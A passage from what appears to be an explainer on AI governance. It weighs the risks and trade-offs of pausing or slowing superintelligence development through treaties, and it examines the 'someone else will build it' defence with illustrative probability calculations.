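The most detailed proposal for stopping is the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues. They do not expect governments to adopt it soon, and they describe stages that would lead up to it. They concede that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. Secrets might also leak through inspections. They support the treaty because they think racing is more dangerous.

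Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Some ways a pause could fail are easier to guard against than others.

A treaty might stop careful developers while secret projects evade it. Suppose a careful developer would build superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe if there were no treaty, and a secret project would build it with a 60% chance. The treaty then lowers the danger only if the chance that a secret project manages to build superintelligence is below one in three. Advanced AI currently needs huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith considers a significant source of leverage. That leverage would shrink if better methods reduced the number of chips needed.

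Governments might ban commercial development but continue their own work in military laboratories, where outsiders could not check it. Tan expects honest inspections to calm both sides while neither is close to building superintelligence, but a country that learns from them that its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. Progress could also be unusually fast after a pause, because chips and ideas would have piled up during it.

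Somebody has to enforce a worldwide halt, and whoever controls the few permitted projects could become very powerful. This is one of Carlsmith's main worries. The AI Futures Project tries to address it by spreading development across more companies and countries, according to Axios, and by making companies open about everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. That openness would help inspectors, but it would also help laggards catch up.

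A pause meant to be temporary may become permanent. Suppose that a ten-year pause would cut the chance of extinction from 50% to 10%. On Bostrom's figures for people alive today, building at once gives an expected 700 years of life, and building after the pause gives about 990. If the pause becomes permanent, the expectation is 40 years. Pausing is therefore better unless the chance of it becoming permanent is more than about 30%. A fixed end date would reduce that chance, but governments can always extend it.

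Not trying to delay AI is risky too. If the danger is real and only a long delay would avert it, refusing to consider one amounts, in Carlsmith's words, to saying that "our plan is to die". He thinks the case for giving governments the ability to slow AI down is especially strong, whether or not they later use it. Creating that ability means giving up much less than a halt would, and it leaves open the decision about whether to slow down.

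A failed attempt at an agreement to slow down would use up some of a country's lead. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if the country wins the race, 60% if its rival wins and 10% if both go slowly. If a failed attempt used up the whole lead, trying would lower the danger only if it had more than a 20% chance of success. If it used up half the lead, so that failure meant a 55% chance of extinction, a chance of success just over 11% would be enough. Negotiating while development continues would use up even less of the lead, though China might then doubt that the offer was serious.

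### "Someone else will do it"

Developers sometimes defend their work by saying that if they did not build superintelligence, someone else would. As a claim about consequences, this defence works only if the rival is certain to build it or would build it more dangerously. Suppose that *q*, the chance that a rival builds it if the developer abstains, is 80%, and that either system would carry a 20% chance of extinction. Abstaining then lowers the chance of extinction from 20% to 16%, which saves about 330 million lives in expectation among people alive today.

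Most developers who use this defence think that their rivals are more dangerous, but they cannot all be right. The claim is also hard to support if nobody can show how safe a superintelligence is. Outsiders can still compare precautions, such as how closely a company watches its models and whether it delays a release after a bad test result. These comparisons might show that one company is more careful than another, but not how likely each company's system is to cause a catastrophe.

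Even when the defence gets the consequences right, it may not excuse the act. A chemist who makes poison gas for a dictator is still responsible for the deaths, even if another chemist would have taken the job. One reason Carlsmith lists why a developer might drop out of the race is that destroying humanity yourself is unacceptable even if someone else is going to do it anyway. A developer could reply that this puts its own innocence above other people's lives. The reply has force if the developer's system would prevent a worse one, as when a careful surgeon steps in to stop a reckless one from operating, but not if it merely adds another dangerous system to the race.

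The prediction that someone else will build it can make itself true, because if two countries each expect the other to race, each has a reason to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, two rational firms race until disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational. Carlsmith warns that announcing that the other side is bound to defect can help cause the defection.

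The forecast may still be correct, but people often support it with the wrong evidence. Critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba's roadmap towards superintelligence, which shows what a Chinese company plans to do while American companies are racing too. A government considering a treaty needs the value of *q* for the case where the United States offers to stop and let inspectors check. The roadmap provides little evidence of what China would do in that case.
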